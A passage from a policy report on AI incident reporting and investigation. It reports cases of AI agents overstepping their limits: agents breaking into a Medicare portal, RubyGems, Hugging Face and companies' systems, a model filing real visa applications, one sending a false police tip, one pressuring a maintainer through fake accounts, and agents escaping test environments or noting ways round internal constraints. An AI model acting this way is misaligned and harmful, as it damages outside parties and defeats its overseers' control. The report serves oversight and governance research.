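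OpenAI could also rely on the Act's exemption for research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers believe this exemption means the Act does not cover testing. If they are right, the EU duty would not apply to most of the cases in the table. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

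### The AI Office's requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

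The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was apparently still seeking this information in October, three months after the Hugging Face breach, though it is basic information for any authority that might need to warn others.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026, although Fischer and Presta describe its work as an investigation, as does Euronews. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies. Proceedings were likely but not certain, since Bloomberg reported that they could begin in December or slip to January.

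OpenAI could also dispute whether the Commission can punish conduct that predates its enforcement powers. Those powers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the breach, although the duty to report serious incidents had by then applied for a year.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) supplies some of the later dates from press reports. In Australian time, the main events were:

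- **19 June:** The agent breaks into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42am.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms the flaw and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency.
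- **19 September:** The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now all heard about the breach.
- **22 September:** Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details.
- **24 September:** The breach becomes public.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach. It took up to 54 days to find and record what its agent had done, and then at least 29 more to send the email. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the second delay. Finding the breach sooner would have required better monitoring of the agent.

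OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had done and offered a briefing. Outsiders normally report software flaws this way, but it was a poor way to tell a government that a company's own agent had already broken in. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, even though Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock.

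The Australian government was then also slow to act. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and Services Australia took twelve days to ask OpenAI for details. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. He called the episode "unacceptable", according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

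OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had wanted to finish its investigation first and give the agencies a detailed account. Australia set up a taskforce and carried out a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The RubyGems attack

RubyGems is a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May, a member of its security team announced "a major malicious attack", and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts. The RubyGems team knew about the attack immediately but didn't know who was behind it.

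Four months later, on 11 September, three outside researchers published evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. Willison summarises their case in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026). Many of the software packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the code seemed to be AI-written. The attackers' behaviour also resembled an earlier incident on disused wikis, which OpenAI had confirmed was the work of its agents. Willison finds this resemblance the most convincing evidence.

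The researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). On 15 September, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI was looking into their findings. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

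A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its legal duty narrowly, since it reported only the Hugging Face incident, the most serious known case.

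OpenAI's account of the facts affects whether it had a duty to report. There was probably no serious incident if its agents were only collecting public information, but there is a stronger case for one if they were trying to steal keys. The company has the logs that could settle the question, so a regulator that relies on the company's description may never learn that a report was due.

The researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role before they published. Willison sees two possible explanations and considers both bad. Either OpenAI's reviews missed the attack, or the company knew about it and stayed silent. The Medicare case makes the first explanation plausible, because OpenAI found that breach only after searching a huge number of old runs. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents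 faster.

### The Anthropic, Google and UK cases

Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The company published an account of the incidents, and the AI Office's inquiries include the case.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. When an outside lab runs the test, it can be less clear who should report a breach. The lab may notice it first, while the developer understands the model better, and each could assume the other will contact the victims.

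In a different kind of accident, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete US visa applications in May and August. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that. Hoefer reports that none were processed and that the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic told the government about the applications itself.

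Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. As in the Medicare case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

A government body, the UK AI Security Institute, ran the July test. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

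### How the cases became known

None of the seven cases seems to have become public through mandatory reporting. GovAI similarly noted in September that the public had learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach is the only clearly described formal report to an AI regulator in these cases. OpenAI filed it after the victim had publicly disclosed the breach, under a law that may not have required it. The companies' voluntary documents left important questions unanswered, and the AI Office later requested information. Legal powers to make such requests can add to what companies disclose voluntarily.

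Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and RubyGems responded to the attack on it within hours, but neither could tell which company's agents were responsible. Outside researchers linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI partly because the agents had left the company's initials in their work, so agents that left fewer clues might never have been traced to a company.

Anthropic's openness about the visa applications had a large effect on policy. But a company that volunteers such information exposes itself to criticism and investigation that it might avoid by keeping quiet, at least until a journalist or researcher finds out.

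None of these accounts describes one government warning another. In the Medicare case, OpenAI contacted the Australian agency directly. The code the agents uploaded to RubyGems collected public data from UK government websites, but none of the accounts mentions anyone notifying the British government. Such warnings may have been given privately.

### The incidents nobody has disclosed

The seven cases cannot show how often agents break into outside systems or whether most companies report promptly, because the table leaves out breaches that developers kept secret or missed by not checking their logs.

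For the same reason, the cases are a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI appears in three of the seven. Its agents may have misbehaved more often, but it also reviewed billions of past runs, and outside researchers were looking specifically for its agents. A company with no known incidents may have safer models or may have searched less thoroughly.

There may be official reports that the public does not know about. California keeps the reports it receives confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The state could have received a report of a more serious event than any of these.

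## Whether events without serious harm should be reported

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records in Australia's Medicare portal. Most legal duties to report apply only after serious harm, so it is unclear whether they cover events like these. According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI framework required companies to report near misses as of April 2026. The main exception to the harm requirement is in the three US state laws, each of which has a clause on models that deceive their developers.

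### The case for a narrow duty

Six leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that favours a narrow reporting duty. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that the law should tie reportable events to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. Officials could receive so many reports under a broad definition that they miss the serious ones. If the definition were vague, each company would interpret the duty differently, and nobody could compare their reports.

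A large volume of reports could delay the response to the most important ones. If an office of six people received 4,000 accounts of odd chatbot behaviour a month, one describing the theft of a powerful model might go unread for weeks. Developers also have a limited number of people who understand a failure, and writing to regulators takes time those people could spend fixing it.

The Forum wants companies to discuss near misses, but through voluntary channels. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this exchange has led to concrete safety improvements, but doesn't describe them. It warns that companies will share less if taking part could require them to report to a regulator.

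A wide duty would also expose unreleased work. A report about a failed test might describe a model that competitors don't know exists, or a flaw in the developer's security that a thief could exploit. The duty could also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, favour wider reporting but acknowledge that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to skip them or do them badly. They suggest setting minimum requirements for the assessments.

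The weakness of the narrow position is that voluntarily shared information may not reach governments. The Forum began by sharing information among its six member companies, all American or American-owned, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments. Officials in Washington might never hear about a near miss discussed in that group, and officials in other countries would be even less likely to.

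### The case for a wide duty

A government that hears only about disasters learns little from its reporting system, because it would have heard about them anyway. Arnold and Llerena also think the state laws require companies to assess incidents too early. To know whether it must report, a company has to judge whether its model used deception and whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Often nobody can judge this without the investigation that a report is supposed to start.

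They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. They think the state laws could cover many more events without becoming too burdensome, because the laws require so little detail.

Near misses are also much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. The ratio for AI is unknown, but if it is similar, a country that collects reports only of serious harm will miss most of the available evidence.

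Sometimes a developer can see only the start of an event. If thieves copy a model, its developer may detect the theft but cannot see what they do with the copy. If they attack a hospital six months later, the hospital may not know which model they used. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that some events should trigger an international warning before anyone has confirmed harm, much as a single case of smallpox does.

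They also point out that small harms can add up. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. An official rating each image separately might never rate one "severe". EU financial rules address a similar problem by requiring banks to count together computer failures that have the same root cause. An AI rule could do the same when three hospitals each report one wrong dose with the same cause.

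Dangerous behaviour may first appear inside the company developing the AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collected some of the evidence in July. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while", and Reuters reported that an agent had left notes on escaping the company's internal constraints. CNAS (2026) also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as saying that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt outsiders than those they contain. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission later had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

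### Gaps in the scope of current duties

OpenAI's report to the AI Office appears to show that the EU's reporting duty works better than California's. Bastians and Herbosch, who consider that breach reportable, think this depends partly on luck.

Whether the developer has to report an agent's escape can depend on what the agent happens to find. If it opens a server full of customers' names and addresses, the developer may have to report a breach of EU privacy law. If the server holds only test images, there may be nothing to report, although the developer made the same mistake.

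GovAI recommends that governments require reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A law probably needs both requirements. California's law covers internal use but few near misses, while the EU's coverage of internal use is less clear, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes. If the EU added near misses without clarifying whether it covers internal use, a developer could still argue that a break-in by an unreleased model was outside the law.

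*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades jurisdictions, includes explicit coverage of near misses in its criteria for incident reporting.

### Open models and agents run by others

Widening the duties on frontier developers would still leave many agents uncovered. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a threshold based on training compute is a poor measure of an agent's danger, which also depends on how independently the agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it. For example, the company behind the label-printing agent probably falls outside all three US state laws.

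Open models, whose weights anyone can download, make this harder. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can search the logs after an incident, but the developer of an open model usually has no logs because the model runs on someone else's computer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that open models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the victims would probably have to report it, since the criminals would be unlikely to do so and the model's developer might not know about it.

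At least one near miss has involved an open model. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

Matias and Zhang want reporting to span the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the business that uses the agent. They are right that there is a gap in reporting, but closing it would involve a huge number of people. Meta's agent system, Muse, reached more than four million users within weeks of its release in September, and no authority could expect them all to learn a legal definition of a near miss. Requiring reports from companies that sell or run agents in risky settings, such as hospitals and water supply, and giving everyone else a simple voluntary form would be more practical.

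### What aviation's near-miss reports have achieved

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

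The crash helped persuade the US aviation regulator to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. The system has received two million reports, an average of more than 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard of voluntary reporting. NASA regularly issues warnings about the hazards it finds, and the reports have contained information that no other source had.

Nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying in the United States has become far safer since 1975, but over the same period airlines adopted better engines, better simulators, and instruments that warn pilots about high ground and other aircraft. The reports can't show the system's effect either, because they are voluntary and a rise in their number may only mean that more pilots have heard of the form.

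There is better evidence that people will report harmless events. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, the aviation regulator receives reports of about 91% of commercial aircraft's collisions with wildlife. Most of these collisions do little or no damage, and people probably report them more readily because pilots aren't blamed for them. By contrast, some of the few companies that joined the American railway scheme left because they thought it was ineffective.

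Near-miss reporting can also be compulsory. Since 2015, EU law has required pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report listed events that could have endangered an aircraft. This is a useful precedent for AI because the best-informed companies often have little reason to share what they know voluntarily.

But the lessons from small events do not always apply to large ones. On 20 April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work. That night the rig exploded, killing eleven people. The managers could learn very little about the pressure in the well from a record of few falls and cuts. For AI, this is a good reason to collect accounts of agents escaping their limits and to leave out most rude or mistaken answers.

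### Whether anyone has measured over-reporting

Nobody appears to have measured over-reporting in AI, and doing so would be difficult before there is a general duty to report near misses. Wei and Heim warn against low thresholds but do not say how many reports would be too many.

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. They can face large fines for missing one, but filing a useless report does them little harm. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of these reports. The figure probably understates their value, because investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank, and the Institute had an interest in a low number. It still suggests that a vague reporting trigger backed by heavy fines can produce many reports that nobody acts on.

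There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, which should keep the number of reports down, but a single developer may have billions of agent runs to check. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that automated monitors already produce so many alerts that staff must spend much of their time sorting them. The monitors also miss incidents. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A duty to report near misses would add to this work, but a careful company has to do most of the sorting anyway.

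Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to keep the burden low. Companies could cover most non-urgent events in periodic reports, and could combine and anonymise them. After an urgent event, a company could send a short notice, then send the details after dealing with the problem. This would address much of the Forum's objection to deadlines that require a full analysis within days.

### Three wordings tested on one event

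Suppose a Californian developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased agent. The agent escapes through a flaw in the test software, which several other developers also use. It guesses a password at a water company in Porto and reaches the controls for adding chlorine to the supply. The developer's staff notice and shut the agent down before it changes anything.

A legislator could choose among three wordings, two of them adapted from the criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose:

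- Harm only: report any event that kills or seriously injures someone, or seriously damages property or infrastructure.
- Harm plus a list: also report the theft of a model, a model's help with a weapon of mass destruction, or loss of control of a model, even if no harm follows.
- Harm plus near misses: also report any event that narrowly avoided serious harm and exposed a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

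The table shows what the developer would have to report if its staff stopped the agent at different points. The third row describes what actually happened.

| What the agent has done when staff stop it | Harm only | Harm plus a list | Harm plus near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to leave the test and failed | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| Reached the internet, but nobody else's systems | No report | One report, if this is "loss of control" | Arguable |
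| Entered the water company's controls | No report | One report, if this is "loss of control" | One report |
| Raised the chlorine dose and put twelve people in intensive care | One report | One report | One report |

With the harm-only wording, California would have nothing to pass on to Portugal. With the list, it would learn that a developer had lost control of an agent, unless the developer's lawyers argued that its staff had never lost control because they could shut the agent down. The near-miss wording would produce the most useful report, because the developer would have to consider whether the failure could affect others. Officials could then warn every developer that uses the same test software. If businesses where agents cause trouble also had to report, the water company would file a second report, and officials might learn about its weak password.

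The near-miss wording is also the least predictable. Suppose that in one year the company's agents try to escape their tests 10,000 times, succeed 20 times, and break into an outsider's systems during two of those escapes, without hurting anyone. A harm-only rule would produce no reports. The list would produce 20 if every escape counts as loss of control, or two if only the break-ins do. Under the near-miss wording, the company might report anything from the two break-ins to all 10,000 attempts, depending on how worried its lawyer is about fines.

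A better list would replace "loss of control" with something a company can check in its logs, such as a model gaining access to someone else's system without permission. The company would then file two reports that year, and could describe the other 18 escapes in a periodic summary. This wording would have covered the breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It would probably have missed Anthropic's 20 visa applications, because anyone is allowed to open that form. Regulators would therefore need the power to add to the list as agents failed in new ways.

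## Who receives the reports and who investigates

The developer in the Porto case knows how its agent escaped from the test and which warnings its staff missed. If it can explain this in confidence to someone who won't punish it, it has little reason to leave anything out. But other developers may then keep using the same faulty test software, and the water company's customers may never hear about the break-in. If the developer has to publish its account, other developers and the customers can learn from it, but so can hackers interested in water companies, competitors curious about the unreleased agent, and lawyers preparing a claim for damages.

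Fear of lawsuits probably makes people less candid. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order the release of their reports, though what they say may differ from what they do. Companies that expect to be sued may also deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less to find. But secrecy has drawbacks too, since manufacturers have used protective court orders and confidential settlements to hide product defects from the public.

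### A regulator or a body that cannot punish

A regulator with the power to fine can demand missing facts and order a company to fix the problem. Wei and Heim cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report problems to such a regulator. But companies answer it defensively. When the US road safety regulator's rules on disclosing defects were unclear, car manufacturers denied defects and gave misleading answers. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite reports that make its supervision look poor.

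A body that cannot punish anyone is likely to receive more reports, but it has to persuade someone else to act on them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has named two American aviation agencies as models for AI, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and can fine them, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations. Copying aviation would mean setting up both kinds of agency.

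A government does not have to rely on companies alone. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes three routes for reports, all leading to an independent outside organisation, which could be a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. In January 2025, CSET followed this with a list of what the reports should contain.

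| Route | Who reports | What the form covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Companies, after incidents and near misses | Harm, causes, technical documents, safeguards, people affected and the company's response |
| Voluntary | Individuals and groups who are under no duty to report | The same subjects, with some answers optional |
| Citizen | The public, journalists and watchdog groups | What happened, which AI system was involved and the circumstances |

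One central authority would set the minimum contents of a report, and other agencies could adapt the form to their industries. This would work well for the hospital agent, because the company has the logs, the nurse has the wrong label, and the patient's family may know about an injury that neither the company nor the nurse has connected to the software.

Direct reports from citizens would probably cover only a small share of cases. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10%. A government could partly solve this by requiring businesses to pass on serious complaints.

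Adding reporting routes can give people more offices to contact, but a single office could receive the reports and forward them. The US Coast Guard already runs an office like this, which takes calls about pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and alerts the agencies responsible.

### Safe harbours and anonymous reports

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, in which a company that reports early and candidly would not be punished based on its own report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also recommends protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

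An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to NASA's scheme within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still use evidence it gets elsewhere. If Australia had offered OpenAI similar terms, it could not have used a prompt email about the Medicare breach to fine the company, but it could have used Services Australia's own logs.

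Under a safe harbour, a careless company could keep making the same mistake and escape punishment each time by reporting it quickly. Limiting how often a company can use the safe harbour would help. A government can also promise leniency only on behalf of authorities it controls. A safe harbour in California would not stop the EU's AI Office from fining the company or a patient in Lisbon from suing it, so the company's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible.

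For voluntary schemes, IAPS suggests that developers pay a deposit, similar to a bond, before joining and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. This would give developers a financial reason to cooperate without a new law, but a deposit large enough to matter to a frontier developer could keep smaller companies out, and someone would have to judge what counts as good faith.

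Employees could also report anonymously. Wei and Heim found that fear of being identified is one of the main reasons people stay silent, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. This fear is reasonable when only five people at an AI company know about a failed test. Anonymous reports are also hard to investigate because nobody can question the sender. Confidential reporting usually works better, since the recipient knows who sent the report but keeps the name secret. An employee's account would be most useful as a check on the company's. After the RubyGems attack, for example, someone with access to OpenAI's logs could have told the AI Office whether the agents had really tried to steal keys.

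### Publishing reports and sharing them among companies

Published summaries are available to everyone, including countries with no arrangement for receiving confidential reports. But a summary vague enough to protect a company's secrets may not help an engineer. The final text of a White House AI framework, which officials showed to companies in early August, had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

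Authorities could release different details to different people. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, suggests telling the public whether access to a model has been paused, who is investigating and when to expect more news. Officials and independent evaluators would get much more detail. Only people working on a fix, or checking it, would see details that could let someone repeat the attack. The post argues that any secrecy should be justified by a specific risk and reviewed later.

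Cybersecurity teams in many countries already label documents in this way, using the Traffic Light Protocol. "Red" information is only for the people who receive it, "amber" can circulate within their organisations and to clients who need it, "green" can go to the wider professional community, and "clear" can go to anyone. The October guide from NIST, NSA and CISA is labelled "clear". The labels rely on trust rather than law, but they are familiar, and using them would not require a treaty.

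Companies can also share reports directly with each other, so the details quickly reach engineers who can use them. Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

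Outsiders cannot judge how well this works. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how companies implement and use the agreement are unclear. In the Porto case, the developer could warn the other five members about the faulty test software, but a Chinese or French developer using the same software would not receive the warning. GovAI wants reporting rules to ensure that lessons reach the whole industry.

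### Who investigates now

Fischer and Presta note that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI investigated itself but also allowed an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to GovAI, the voluntary investigations of this and other recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. An investigator who depends on a company's permission cannot easily follow the evidence beyond what the company has agreed to share.

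Many American officials have also started inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general. Alabama, California, Florida and Montana have separate inquiries, and California's attorney general has served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. These officials have real powers, but most of them are looking for violations of the law, and none has the job of explaining the technical failure to other developers. Congress has not specified who should investigate AI incidents or how long an investigation should take, as Axios reported in September.

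That month, experts called for a new federal agency to investigate such incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). CSET had recommended an independent investigative agency in 2025, because some facts are not apparent when a company files its first report.

### What an independent investigator would need

The NTSB can issue subpoenas, so it does not have to rely on airlines to cooperate voluntarily. US law also bars lawyers from using the agency's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, although they can use the underlying facts. This makes it easier for the manufacturer's engineers to help with an investigation. Wei and Heim write that companies also want to take part because doing so gives them access to information about the incident.

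The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major hacks, was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board but was much weaker. It had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025, the government dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. An AI investigator would need legal powers and some protection from politicians who don't like what it is investigating.

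The main objection to a new agency is that it could take years to become useful, because few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them and AI companies pay those people very well. GovAI would limit independent investigations to sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which seems right while there are so few qualified investigators.

Investigators should also look beyond the model. Nguyen and colleagues argue that describing agents as "rogue" or "misaligned" can help a company's defence by drawing attention away from how managers designed the test. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, on-call staff advised that a flagged test could continue, and an investigator who examined only the model would not learn why.

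### The records a company has to keep

GovAI recommends that governments specify which data frontier developers must preserve. The October federal guide already calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did, according to Hoefer, but it is voluntary. NIST still lists evidence collection as future work. To reconstruct one agent's actions, an investigator would probably need:

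- the instructions that the agent received, and any outside text that it read
- the version of the model and the safeguards in use
- the reasoning that the agent wrote out
- every command it gave and the response
- the network addresses and passwords it used
- the alerts that staff saw and what they decided to do

How long a company keeps its logs matters as much as what they contain. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and outside researchers took four months to link its agents to RubyGems. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days might never be able to explain either kind of event.

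Investigators lost evidence in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time, so new sound overwrote the crew's conversation from the emergency.

Keeping full logs of every run would be expensive for a developer with billions of agent runs, and the logs may contain users' private conversations. A developer could compromise by keeping a short record of every run for a year and the full record of any run that triggers an alert. The short records would at least let the developer search for incidents its monitors missed. The federal guide also advises developers to use computers set up for a single test where possible. Doing so helps contain an agent, but developers would have to save the logs elsewhere before wiping the machine.

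### Tracing an agent to its operator

If an unknown agent breaks into the water company in Porto, investigators would normally trace it in three steps:

1. The water company finds the network address from which the agent connected.
2. The cloud company that owns the address looks up which customer was renting the computer.
3. That customer searches its logs for the agent and the instructions it was following.

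Any of these steps can fail. The agent may have connected through a computer it had hacked, the cloud company may be in a country that won't help, or the customer may have deleted its logs. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the intruder only by comparing what each had found.

GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to link agents to their operators. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* proposes lasting, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. For example, an agent could digitally sign each request to a water company, which would check the signature against a public register and refuse unsigned requests. IAPS also proposes an exchange in which major model and cloud companies would work together to detect and stop agents that carry out attacks.

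Identifiers would help most with agents that are behaving normally or have made a mistake. Criminals would remove them, and an escaped agent using a stolen password might look like a human employee. The register would still be useful, because a business could treat any agent without an identifier as suspicious.

Investigators who find an agent's operator may still not know who was responsible. Someone else may have hidden instructions on a web page that the agent read, an attack called prompt injection. To distinguish this from an agent acting without instructions, investigators need to know what the agent had read.

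### Who checks that the company fixes the problem

GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, and having someone check that they carry out those plans. OpenAI's experience shows why this matters, because its agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the company resumed cybersecurity tests following an earlier incident. An outsider with the power to delay the restart might have asked whether OpenAI understood the earlier incident.

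Recommendations alone can take a long time to have an effect. In 2018, the NTSB asked for cockpit recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, but the FAA still did not require them when the Alaska Airlines accident happened more than five years later. The FAA has to reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, so the public can at least see which ones it has not adopted.

In the EU, the AI Office could probably receive and investigate incident reports about general-purpose models, since it can demand information and restrict a model's sale. No American agency clearly has an equivalent role. The Frontier Model Forum, which is wary of broad reporting duties, rightly notes that a duty to report does not give the recipient the staff or skills to respond.

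### Sharing a confidential report abroad

A regulator usually needs legal permission to send a company's secrets to another country. The EU AI Act allows this under a confidentiality arrangement, while California's law lists only domestic recipients. Regulators in other fields have found ways to share such information across borders.

| Arrangement | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Securities regulators' agreement, 2002 | More than 120 regulators can request financial records from each other for investigations | A regulator can refuse in the national interest |
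| EU-US commitment on medicines, 2017 | The US regulator can send full factory inspection reports, including trade secrets | It covers only medicines |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, 2001 | One country can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days | It is for criminal investigations, and China and Russia are not members |
| International rules on air accidents | The countries that designed and built an aircraft can join the investigation | The country where it crashed normally leads |

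The medicines arrangement is closest to the hospital case because it lets regulators exchange trade secrets when patients' safety is at stake. The cybercrime convention could help preserve logs held abroad, but it may not apply if an agent acted on its own and nobody committed a crime. Wei and Heim also describe tiered systems in which national authorities pass on only the reports that matter to other countries, so an international body does not have to read every report.

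Joint investigations can work even when countries disagree. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, French experts read the flight recorders, and American investigators took part because the aircraft was American. The Americans disputed parts of the final report and published their own comments. A similar arrangement for AI incidents would let Australian officials lead an investigation of the Medicare breach, with American officials helping them get OpenAI's records.

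### Rival states and classified information

Cooperation is harder between rival countries. The US and Chinese securities regulators both signed the 2002 agreement, but China refused for years to let American inspectors see the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges, China gave the inspectors full access, so they could check the files themselves instead of relying on a summary from Beijing. There is no comparable pressure on countries to share AI incident reports.

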